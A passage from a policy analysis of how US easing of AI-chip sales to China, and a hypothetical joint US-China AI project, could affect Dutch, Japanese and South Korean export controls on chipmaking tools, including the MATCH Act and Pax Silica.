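South Korean companies are exposed to China in less visible ways. Besides its memory factories in China, SK Hynix has a packaging operation there, according to Culpium's *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You*. China's competition regulator approved SK Hynix's purchase of Intel's flash business on condition that the company kept to a "reasonable pricing policy" until December 2026. In its prospectus, SK Hynix warns that this will limit price rises in China during a shortage. The company has to ask the regulator to waive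 the condition, which does not lapse automatically. SK Hynix also mentions that in 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products made by Micron, its American competitor.

Most of this damage should be left out of R, because China acted against the Netherlands over Nexperia and against Japan over Taiwan, and neither government could have avoided the damage by licensing more lithography machines. The episodes do, however, make a Chinese threat over export controls easier to believe.

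Washington may also be able to bargain away some Chinese retaliation. Trump and Xi agreed a truce at the end of October 2025, after which China suspended its new rare-earth rules and allowed Nexperia's exports to resume. The Dutch benefited from this deal, but they had not negotiated it and could hardly count on the next one to help them.

### A worked example: the Netherlands and exemption B

Suppose the Dutch government must decide whether to keep blocking exports of immersion DUV machines to China's advanced fabs, and Washington then grants exemption B, which covers only finished AI chips. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration and, except for e, are in millions of euros a year.

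| Term | Before | After, if the case weakens | After, if the case strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, expected harm | 4,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| e, fraction prevented | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| S = e × T | 1,000 | 450 | 1,200 |
| W, American rewards and penalties | 600 | 450 | 700 |
| **S + W** | **1,600** | **900** | **1,900** |
| L, lost sales | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| R, Chinese retaliation | 700 | 500 | 500 |
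| **L + R** | **1,200** | **1,100** | **1,000** |
| **Result** | Keep (+400) | Drop (−200) | Keep (+900) |

In both "after" columns, China retaliates less because relations have improved, but the columns differ on almost everything else. The Dutch government drops the control if the case for it weakens, even though keeping it would provoke less Chinese retaliation than before.

In the weaker case, restoring T, W or L alone to its original value would not be enough to keep the control in place. Restoring e alone would be enough, by a margin of 100. Other invented numbers could give a different answer, but how much the control still achieves deserves the closest examination.

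### How an exemption weakens the case

#### The control achieves less

If Chinese fabs could make 100 units of computing power a year with allied tools and 40 without them, the control would remove 60 units, or 60% of China's supply. If the project then brought in 200 units of American chips, China would have 300 units with the tools and 240 without. The control would still remove 60 units, but only 20% of the total, so an allied minister might reasonably question whether it was worth the trouble.

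This reasoning assumes that China can use the imported chips for anything, but Exemption B ties them to a place and a purpose. If those conditions hold, the supply for everything outside the project, including weapons and a rival AI programme, is still either 100 or 40, and the control does almost as much good as before. Even perfect guards can't prevent all leakage, because Chinese labs that train models on the project's chips can use their own chips for other work. But e would fall much further if China could move the imported chips, or if Washington let the project grow into an ordinary sales channel.

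#### The threat looks smaller

The three allies rely partly on American assessments of what China could do with advanced chips. If the United States sends its best chips to Chinese data centres, allied ministers will find it harder to persuade their parliaments that selling China an older lithography machine is dangerous. Mastanduno's history suggests that allied support for an embargo depends on a convincing military reason for it.

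A similar argument appeared in Washington after Trump approved sales of the H200. In February, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argued that strict chip controls made sense if superintelligence was close, but that progress seemed to have levelled off. AI has improved rapidly since then, so the argument's main premise no longer holds.

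A joint project might even raise T. Governments would probably build frontier AI with a rival only if they thought the technology was dangerous to everyone. If Washington gave that reason, an ally could conclude that a second, secret project in China would be worse than it had thought, and that the tools needed to supply one should be controlled more strictly. If Washington presented the project mainly as a trade deal, the ally would conclude the opposite.

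#### American firms earn while allied firms abstain

Martin found that other countries cooperate more when the leading country bears visible costs. Exemption B would instead benefit the US, since Nvidia would gain a customer while ASML still had to refuse one. The US government might also profit directly. Under the terms for the H200, it collects 25% of the sale price, according to the same Brookings article. Dutch and Japanese officials would then be asking their companies to give up sales for a policy that earned money for the US Treasury.

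Exemption B is less unfair than it looks, because some allied companies would also benefit. SK Hynix and perhaps Samsung would get new orders for the memory inside Nvidia's chips, and Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would gain indirectly when TSMC expanded.

#### Industry gains an argument

An exemption would make it easier for a company to justify asking its government to allow sales to China, though it would give the company no new reason to want them. A toolmaker could argue that Washington no longer treats all advanced computing in China as a threat, and that only non-American companies are still losing sales under the old policy. In the weaker case in the table, L rises from 500 to 600 because ministers give more weight to the sales ASML has lost, even though it loses no additional ones.

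ASML already argues that restrictions defeat their own purpose. Dassen told reporters in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an interest in saying so, but TrendForce notes that Chinese toolmakers are taking sales from European and American firms as well as Japanese ones. The sales figures cannot separate growth caused by the controls from growth caused by subsidies that Beijing would have paid anyway.

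### Why tool controls may matter more when chips are on sale

Selling China the best AI chips while refusing to sell it the machines for making them is consistent if the aim is to keep China dependent, because the seller can stop delivering chips at any time. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, described this aim in July 2025, when he spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

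In the invented figures from earlier, the tool control removes only a fifth of China's supply while 200 units a year arrive from abroad. If relations collapse and the shipments stop, new supply falls to 100 units a year with the tools or 40 without them, so the control again removes 60%. The chips already delivered will keep working. The control works like insurance, and it is worth more if a Chinese AI industry has grown used to imports and has a lot to lose. A large project might also take orders away from Chinese chip designers, leaving them with less money and experience.

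This works only if China lets itself become dependent, and Beijing knows the danger. When it approved some imports of American chips, it attached conditions meant to protect its drive for self-reliance, according to the same Brookings article. If China joined a project, it might accept foreign chips for that project and reserve the rest of its market for companies like Huawei. Chinese fabs would then want allied tools as much as ever, and the controls would keep their original purpose but lack the additional value as insurance.

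Washington would also have to be willing to stop the shipments. If doing so would wreck the joint project and perhaps its safety work, the threat would be less believable and the insurance less reliable.

The argument that sales keep China dependent can also be applied to chipmaking tools. Fouquet sees little competition from Chinese lithography companies, which have made unremarkable progress and have weak motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). If their motivation is weak because Chinese fabs can still buy from ASML, further restrictions would strengthen it, as Dassen argues. Investors are less sure that ASML is safe from Chinese competition. Huxiu reports that rumours of a Chinese breakthrough in DUV lithography caused toolmakers' shares to fall sharply in July.

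A reasonable compromise would be to keep selling the machines that Chinese companies are close to making themselves and to refuse to sell the others. EUV machines clearly belong in the second group. Immersion DUV machines are harder to classify, because refusing to sell a machine does little good once a Chinese company can make an adequate one, and the refusal may lead Chinese companies to develop one sooner.

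#### What a place in the project is worth

Allies might also keep their controls if they had to do so to stay in the project. Membership would have some value to them because they need American technology. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Japan's Noetra programme, which is developing AI models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. It also describes an American directive in June 2026 that required Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the order. Guaranteed access to the project's models would protect an ally from a similar loss of access.

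Membership raises W only if Washington would expel an ally that loosened its controls. The project might need that ally's machines or memory, and Washington would struggle to justify expelling the Netherlands while China remained a member. An ally left out of the project would have no membership to lose by selling to China, and might resent being asked to protect a programme that benefited two rivals.

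### How backfill by one ally affects the next

Each ally's choice also depends on what the others do. Return to the "before" column in the table, and suppose that Japan allows Nikon to supply half of the immersion machines that ASML has to refuse. The Dutch control now prevents half as much harm, so e falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and S from 1,000 to 500. S + W is then 1,100, which is less than the 1,200 on the other side. The Dutch government would drop the control even without an exemption. (Nikon sells far fewer immersion machines than ASML, so half is generous.)

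Backfill can therefore lead other allies to loosen their controls once one has done so. The first to loosen risks facing Washington's anger alone. The second can cite the first as a precedent, and its own controls are already less useful. By then, the last ally's companies may have lost customers to competitors under signed contracts, and China can concentrate its pressure on that one country. Each government has to worry about being last, even if all three would prefer to keep the controls together.

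The run depends on competitors being able to replace one another. Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASM International both sell deposition tools, so more generous Japanese licensing could undermine a Dutch refusal. But no company can replace ASML in EUV. Even if Japan sold China everything it makes, a shortage of lithography machines would still hold Chinese fabs back. The Dutch refusal might then achieve more than before, because it would be the only serious obstacle left. It would also cost more in lost sales, since Chinese fabs full of new Japanese tools would want more machines from ASML.

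Chinese companies can backfill too, and no agreement among the allies would stop them. As their tools improve, e falls for everyone, whether or not there is a joint project.

South Korea's most important competitor in memory is the American company Micron, the only large maker of HBM outside China besides SK Hynix and Samsung. Exemption B would keep the American ban on separate HBM stacks, so Micron would not compete with them for Chinese orders. If exemption C let Micron sell to Chinese chipmakers, a new South Korean control would send Micron the orders that SK Hynix and Samsung had to refuse. Few governments would accept that, whatever they thought of the security risk.

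## What did allies do when Washington eased its own chip controls in 2025 and 2026?

Between July 2025 and November 2026, Washington let Nvidia sell China AI chips that it had previously blocked. The sales resembled exemption B without a joint project, so they are the closest evidence of how the three allies would respond to one. None of the three is known to have dropped a control in response, and the Dutch and Japanese governments kept restricting chipmaking tools. But few of the chips reached Chinese data centres, and the allies had other reasons to keep their controls.

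### What Washington allowed

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, keeping its processing power below the American limits then in force. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for it anyway, and sales stopped. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) puts the cost to Nvidia at about $2.5 billion of undeliverable chips in one quarter and possibly $8 billion in the next. In July the government promised licences. In August Trump confirmed that in return Nvidia would give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China, and that its American competitor AMD would do the same for a comparable chip.

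Few Chinese companies bought the H20 after that. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the chip and discouraged companies from ordering it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

On 8 December 2025 Trump offered to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from FDD, a hawkish Washington research institute, describes the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the H20 and notes that Trump offered AMD and Intel similar terms.

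The rule of 15 January 2026 put this offer into effect, as an analysis on the legal website JD Supra explains. Case-by-case review applies to chips below two limits, a total processing performance of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. This covers the H200 but not Nvidia's best chips. An exporter may send China at most half as many chips of a given model as customers in the United States have received. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

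TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the Bureau of Industry and Security offered the easier review only for exports from the United States. Nvidia therefore had to bring the chips to the United States first, where an independent laboratory tested samples and the government charged a 25% import tariff. The government probably took its share through an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Exports of the same chips to China from a third country still faced a presumption of denial.

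This detour kept the allies out of the trade. A Japanese company that assembled H200 servers could not send them to China under the new terms, so METI had little need to decide whether to license such sales under its own chip control.

### Beijing limited the sales too

By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According to Fudan University, each could buy up to 75,000 H200s, or about 750,000 in all. Nvidia had not delivered any. Trump told reporters that China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to". According to the Fudan article, he left out the American conditions and security reviews, which were also holding up the sales.

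Both explanations were true at first. In February, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent* (2026) found American security reviews unfinished and Chinese import rules still pending. In July, Washington had licensed more buyers but deliveries remained negligible, as Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported. The first chips arrived in August, after Beijing began granting import licences case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. (James gives the allowance as up to 100,000 chips per company, not 75,000.)

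*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so these chips had already passed the American controls and needed only Chinese approval.

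Beijing had several reasons for caution. The Fudan article mentions fears that someone could tamper with the chips while they were in the United States. It also argues that accepting the revenue share and one-sided testing would amount to recognising American authority over the supply chain. China also had a domestic industry to protect, which supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in the Chinese market in 2025.

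A joint project would run into the same objections. Exemption B would set conditions on where the chips are located and how they are used, and these are stricter than anything Beijing objected to in the H200 sales. China might accept such conditions from a body it helped govern, but the H200 sales give no reason to assume it would.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne reports that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The stock in Hong Kong would be reason enough to stop, but politics in Washington had also shifted. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners 2026) argues that opponents of trade with China gained the upper hand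 again because of new revelations about chip smuggling and the declining influence of Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales as Nvidia's chief executive.

### What the allies did in the same months

The table sets the American steps beside those of the three allies.

| Period | Washington | The three allies |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | Stops H20 sales; drops a planned worldwide licensing system for AI chips | The Netherlands adds measuring and inspection equipment to its list; Japan adds tools and AI chips |
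| July–August 2025 | Allows H20 sales for a 15% share; tells Samsung and SK Hynix that their standing authorisation will end | No known change |
| September–November 2025 | Agrees a truce with China | Newer Dutch immersion machines move to the EU list; the Netherlands keeps the older ones on its own |
| December 2025–February 2026 | Allows H200 sales for a 25% share | Japan and South Korea join Pax Silica, an American supply-chain group; Japan revises its list |
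| May–June 2026 | Has approved about ten Chinese buyers | The Netherlands joins Pax Silica |
| August–November 2026 | Nvidia delivers some H200s, then stops; Washington restricts remote access | No known change to tool controls |

The additions completed work that officials had already begun, so they don't show that allies tightened controls to make up for American sales. Japan had published its draft in January 2025, before Washington eased anything, and the European Commission adopted its new list in September, three months before Trump's decision on the H200.

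The better evidence comes from two occasions when an ally revised its control list and could have quietly removed items. The Dutch government reissued its national list in November 2025, four months after the H20 reversal, and kept the NXT:1970i and 1980i on it. Japan revised its list in February 2026, two months after Trump's H200 announcement, and is not known to have lifted any controls on chipmaking tools for China.

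Licensing practice is harder to judge. In October, Rochefort (2026) reported in *Les ventes d’ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %* that ASML's sales to China had risen by 109% in a single quarter. Freer licensing could explain the jump, but so could ordinary variation between quarters, because ASML sells a small number of very expensive machines, many of which need no Dutch licence. ASML left its July forecast of China's share for the whole year unchanged, so the jump was probably a matter of timing. Japan's five large toolmakers sold less to China than the year before, which gives no sign that METI was granting licences more freely.

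South Korea had few controls to loosen and is not known to have added any. Washington did, however, treat its companies unevenly. In August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia could sell AI chips to China, but later that month the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Samsung and SK Hynix would lose their standing permission to equip their Chinese factories. South Korea had the best grounds for complaint of any ally, yet it joined Pax Silica four months after that announcement, which suggests that unequal treatment alone is not enough to end an ally's cooperation.

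### Did allies cite the American sales as a reason to relax?

Almost no allied ministers or companies publicly made the obvious argument that if Nvidia may sell China its second-best chips, ASML should be free to sell China its second-best machines.

The closest Dutch example is a reply to the television programme Nieuwsuur, in which ASML (2025) defended its already legal sales of older machines and remarked in passing that China can buy advanced chips, for example from Nvidia, as far as the US government permits. ASML did not ask for new sales to be allowed, and no Dutch minister is known to have said even that much. Little of what Japanese and South Korean officials and executives tell their own press reaches foreign coverage, so the lack of a well-known example from either country is weaker evidence that none exists.

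ASML doubted the controls before the American H200 sales. In September 2024 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, was already finding it "harder and harder" to see them as a matter of national security (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as “economically motivated”*). The company's lobbying in 2026 therefore cannot count as a reaction to those sales.

ASML's reasoning has moved close to Washington's. On a Semafor programme in November 2026, Fouquet, its chief executive, accepted that controls should protect very advanced technology but warned against leaving a country with no hope, since it would then put two or three times the effort into its own machines. Selling China older equipment would keep it dependent, according to the account in *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Washington had used much the same argument for chips. When the Bureau of Industry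 and Security (2026) announced the January rule, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Officials who accept this argument for chips will find it awkward to reject it for lithography.

Dutch ministers treated export controls as a matter of national sovereignty. In May 2026 the government told parliament, in answers published by the Tweede Kamer, that each country is responsible for its own export control law. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen repeated the point in Beijing on 25 November, 凤凰网 reports. Both were responding to the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to tighten their controls, but the same principle would also let a government keep its controls when Washington relaxes its own.

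The loudest objections to the H200 decision came from Americans. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, called it "nuts", according to Brookings, and FDD warned of the precedent for later negotiations. CEPA, another Washington think tank, quoted Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security describing the policy as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington". His complaint, which one might have expected from an ally, was that Washington was asking its partners to coordinate export controls while it sold H200s to China.

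The allies' silence may have been tactical. A Dutch minister who cited the H200 as a reason to license more machines would have given Congress an argument for the MATCH Act. The cabinet instead wanted to look like a reliable partner so that Congress would accept the existing Dutch restrictions as sufficient, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The Dutch may have been blunter with American officials in private.

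### China's request for memory

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on HBM as part of a trade deal. With separate HBM stacks, Huawei and other Chinese designers could build more and better chips of their own. Buying H200s doesn't give them that option, because the memory in an H200 is fixed beside Nvidia's processor.

Beijing made this request to Washington, although South Korean companies make most of the memory. That is consistent with the law, because the American rule is the main barrier and Seoul would have had little say unless it wrote its own control.

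Washington did not grant the request, but it did allow the sale of finished chips containing such memory. Each H200 contains six stacks, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong hold about 3.6 million. If the stacks came from Nvidia's usual suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung made most of them, though Micron also supplies some. The January rule requires exporters to declare how much memory each package contains and have a laboratory confirm it, so American officials were in effect deciding how much South Korean memory could enter China this way.

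South Korean firms thus gained from the American easing without asking their own government for anything. This may partly explain why nobody in Seoul is known to have protested. It also means we still don't know how South Korea, the ally with the weakest controls of its own, would respond to eased restrictions on the product China most wanted from it.

### Pax Silica and the demand to choose sides

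Within days of announcing the H200 sales, Washington launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure supplies from critical minerals to AI models without relying on China. The founding signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia, according to CEPA. Taiwan and the Netherlands attended only as guests, despite being home to TSMC and ASML. The declaration is not binding, and CEPA criticises its vague commitments and unclear membership criteria. Still, the group is supposed to move its members towards joint projects and export controls, which makes it the closest thing the United States and the three allies have to a common forum on chips.

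The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the non-binding declaration on 23 June 2026, the same day as the European Commission. The government said it had waited so that it could act together with its European partners. Gore-Langton points out that Sjoerdsma had come to Washington mainly to argue against the MATCH Act, and that a few weeks earlier the Dutch government had blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, the company that runs the country's digital login system. So the Dutch were moving closer to Washington on supply chains while resisting it on ASML and data. This does not fit well with a simple account in which the H200 sales drove allies away. But the declaration committed the Dutch to little, and they wanted something in return.

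By August about two dozen countries had joined Pax Silica, including Kazakhstan, which has large mineral reserves. Kazakhstan had also joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi launched in July. In response, the State Department drafted a letter to 35 governments. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing", the draft reads. It calls Pax Silica incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", but does not name China. Reuters, whose report appeared in The Jerusalem Post, could not establish when officials would send the letter or whether they would change it first.

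A joint project with China would put Washington in an odd position, because the United States would be building frontier AI with the country it wanted its partners to avoid. An American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". Washington could reply that the official objected to an initiative "designed by China", whereas the United States would have helped to design the joint project. American officials could also say that a project for one purpose leaves the rest of the supply chain untouched, and that the project's expectations do not conflict with American ones because Americans negotiated them.

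Kazakhstan could say nearly all of this too. In its own view, it did not join the Chinese organisation to undermine Pax Silica, and it can claim to keep the two separate. The letter would then amount to a claim that only Washington may decide which dealings with China are compatible with membership. Some members would accept that because they need American technology, but they would be less likely to accept a lecture about commitment.

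For the three allies, the practical danger probably lies more in arguments over particular sales than in their joining Xi's organisation. As of August, Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groups. If METI licensed a deposition tool for a Chinese fab and Washington objected that a trusted partner should not supply China's AI industry, Japanese officials could correctly reply that the United States was supplying it too, through the project. Washington would then have to argue from what each machine could do outside the project. That case can be strong, but it is slower and more technical to make than an appeal to loyalty.

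Membership of Pax Silica has not protected countries from American controls either. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Singapore, a founding signatory, because the chips might end up in China. A member deciding whether to follow Washington on export controls would have reason to ask what it gets in return.

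### How far the episode can stand in for a joint project

Some of the arguments that allied controls would fracture depend only on what Washington announces, and this episode is evidence about those. From December 2025 it was public knowledge that Nvidia could sell powerful chips to China, that ASML could not sell its best machines there, and that the US Treasury would profit. If resentment of this unfairness were enough by itself to end allied controls, some sign of that should have appeared within a year, but none has, at least in published law.

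An allied control achieves less if China can get plenty of computing power elsewhere, but the easing barely tested this because Chinese companies received too few H200s to make much difference. A joint project that delivered hundreds of thousands of chips to working data centres would be a much harder test. The easing also came during a boom. Zhang reports that Fouquet expected construction of new Chinese fabs to support demand into 2027 and beyond, even under the existing restrictions, so ASML could do very well without asking for looser controls.

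Most of the other disputes under way at the time discouraged allies from loosening their controls. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China, which ASML denied, according to DutchNews. With that accusation in the air and the MATCH Act before Congress, the Dutch government was unlikely to relax its controls. Japan was in a bitter quarrel with Beijing over Taiwan, so any concession on chipmaking tools would have looked like yielding to pressure. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two governments kept their controls because they believed in them or because the timing was bad.

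Reiners describes Europe's China policy as "fundamentally defensive" and argues that European capitals do not share Washington's interest in holding back Chinese AI. Dutch licensing criteria fit this description, since they concern weapons, dependence and the country's own technological lead. If Reiners is right, an American decision to sell China AI chips removed a reason for controls that the Dutch had never relied on much. The same would be true of a joint project, which would be a mildly encouraging sign for allied controls.

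Allies could also easily regard the sales as temporary. Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it in July. It allowed the H200 in December, and Nvidia had stopped shipping it by the following November. An ally that repealed its controls in January 2026 to match American policy would have been out of step before the year ended, so waiting made sense whatever its ministers thought of the merits. A joint project would rest on an agreement meant to last for years, and its American sponsors would have to defend it on security grounds, so allied governments would have more reason to treat it as a settled change and adjust their own policies.

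Washington eased its controls on chips but not on chipmaking tools. Exemption C would involve two things that this easing did not: an American request that Dutch and Japanese officials license machines for China, and American toolmakers regaining customers that ASML and Tokyo Electron still have to refuse.

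## Could Washington compel allies to keep controls while exempting a project?

Washington could probably stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from selling China most of their advanced chipmaking tools for use outside a joint project, even if the Dutch and Japanese governments allowed the sales. Both companies depend on American technology, and American law can set conditions on its use. But this power applies to companies, and Washington cannot order a foreign government to keep a licensing rule, inspect shipments or share what it knows about Chinese buyers. In 1982, Washington tried to overrule European governments on trade with the Soviet Union and gave up within five months.

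### How American law reaches a Dutch or Japanese machine

The Bureau of Industry and Security could claim authority in two ways over an etching machine that Tokyo Electron builds in Japan for a Chinese fab. One is the foreign direct product rule, which can cover almost any modern tool because American equipment probably helped to make the chips inside it.

The other way is to count American parts. Normally, a foreign machine bound for China is subject to American law if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. A lithography machine worth tens of millions of euros can contain important American parts and still fall below 25%, so Washington has cut the threshold to zero for some tools.

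Once American law applies, the company needs an American licence, which the Bureau can refuse. The Bureau now mostly leaves Dutch and Japanese exports alone because its 2024 rule exempts 33 countries, including both. It could remove either from the list by issuing a new rule, without asking Congress. A company that ignored the rule would risk fines of up to twice the value of the sale. Washington could also cut the company off from American technology and seize its assets, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. ASML would have to take these threats seriously because it has factories in California and Connecticut.

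Washington could also control a part before it leaves the United States, instead of the finished machine. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for lithography machines. The Bureau could let Cymer send them to the Netherlands on condition that none goes into a machine for China. If ASML broke the condition, it could lose light sources for all its customers. The same method works for machines already in China, because parts of a DUV light source wear out and need replacing.

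Controlling the export of American parts is probably the strongest form of pressure. American officials would not need Dutch customs to stop any shipments, and few governments dispute that a country may control goods leaving its own territory. The Dutch government could still object that the American condition would still apply once the part is built into a Dutch product.

### The limits of withholding parts

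Washington can credibly threaten to withhold parts for ASML's Chinese orders, but a threat to cut ASML off completely would be hard to believe, because a complete cut-off would hurt American companies within months. TSMC needs ASML's EUV machines to make Nvidia's chips, and Intel needs them for its own fabs in the United States.

Some American parts also have substitutes. The Japanese company Gigaphoton makes DUV light sources too, so Washington would need Japan's help to keep a determined Dutch government from finding another supplier. EUV light sources have no alternative supplier. Replacing American parts throughout a machine would take years, but each time Washington uses the threat, ASML and its customers have more reason to start replacing them.

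American pressure could also weaken the allied control it was meant to protect. If an American rule already blocks every sale of Dutch chipmaking machines to China, the Dutch control prevents almost no additional harm and loses almost no additional sales, but China may still punish the Netherlands for it. Dutch ministers could then reasonably drop the control and let Washington take the blame. If a later American president waived the American rule, neither country would block the sales.

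### What the MATCH Act would require

The Bureau already has most of these powers but has chosen not to use them fully against the Netherlands and Japan. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would force it to. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the House version on 2 April. Republican senators Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and Democratic senators Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer introduced the Senate version on 13 April.

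The Senate bill covers all immersion DUV machines, including the older ones that the Dutch government now licenses case by case. It also covers cryogenic etching machines, cobalt deposition equipment and the tools that make vertical connections through chips, which manufacturers need to stack HBM. China could not buy any of these for a Chinese-owned fab. A second set of restrictions covers anything subject to American law, including chips, that is bound for a Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips or for any facility of certain companies. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* names Huawei and the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and describes the aim as cutting off all foreign exports, servicing and technical support to their facilities.

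The bill defines servicing broadly, to include repair, calibration, software updates, remote diagnosis, training and even advice on good maintenance. This definition would close the gap in the current Dutch rules, which allow an engineer to adjust a machine in China with ordinary tools.

Under the Senate bill, events would unfold like this:

1. Within 60 days, American officials list the tools and facilities covered. They start negotiating with allied governments as soon as the bill becomes law.
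2. By day 150, they certify to Congress either that each ally has adopted controls with "the same practical effect" as the American ones, or that diplomacy has failed.
3. If diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department applies American controls to that ally's tools, either directly or by restricting essential parts. It also refuses licences for servicing at the facilities covered.
4. If the ally later adopts its own controls, the Commerce Department may lift the American ones. If the ally then weakens them, the department must reimpose its controls within 60 days of officials finding this.

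Toolmakers and allied governments won some concessions in the House. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) originally matched the Senate bill on most of these points. Baumgartner then offered a milder replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The main differences are these:

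| | Senate bill | House replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days, once | 60 days, once |
| Licences for new tools | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Licences for servicing | Policy of denial | Licence needed, but no policy of denial |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 30 May 2027 under the Senate's deadline or 28 August 2027 under the House's, not counting any extension.

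The softer servicing terms matter a great deal to ASML. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that foreign companies would still need a licence to service equipment at the covered facilities, but officials would no longer refuse by default. Officials are asked to certify that American and allied servicing applications face "the same standard", but the wording does not clearly define that standard, which leaves them plenty of discretion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the House also dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools but left the core of the bill intact.

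### Why its sponsors want it

The sponsors argue that China's progress in advanced chips depends on machines it cannot yet make, and that it can still buy too many of these machines from allies. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that without these tools China "likely won't be able to" make its own chips "for years to come" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). His claim is too strong, since Chinese fabs already make chips with older and domestic equipment, but it is much more plausible for making advanced AI chips in large numbers.

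There is also the commercial argument that American toolmakers must obey stricter rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. The toolmakers have complained about this since 2022, and Freifeld reports that they still consider the competition unfair. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) promises controls that apply uniformly to American and allied companies. According to ChinaTalk, Washington used to adopt stricter controls first and give its allies time to catch up, but Congress now thinks they have had long enough.

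The Senate text presents a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives as preferable to compulsion, calling it the "best and most sustainable path to alignment". A deadline could help a friendly Dutch minister tell ASML that the alternative to an agreement is worse. It could also make agreement harder, because a minister who agreed before the deadline would appear to have given in to Washington.

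### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026 (wtfvote.us, *MATCH Act*). By July, members of Congress were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act on AI chip sales and the Chip Security Act on chip smuggling. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) called the move a new escalation in the technology rivalry. Attaching the bills would improve their chances of passing because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

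On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last that the three bills needed to join the package, and Bloomberg expected the text within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

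On 8 December 2026, the MATCH Act had support from the key committee chairs but was not law, and its place in the defence bill was uncertain. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published that day, reports that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considers the act too broad and thinks it may be left out of the defence bill. If Congress cannot amend it in time, it could be delayed until 2027. Gallego still expects enough support in Congress to keep restricting advanced chip technology.

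### The Dutch government's objection

The Dutch government's stated objection is mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. According to Stanciuc, a foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico in November that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners". Under that position, the Netherlands could still restrict the same machines by its own decision, as it already does for many of them.

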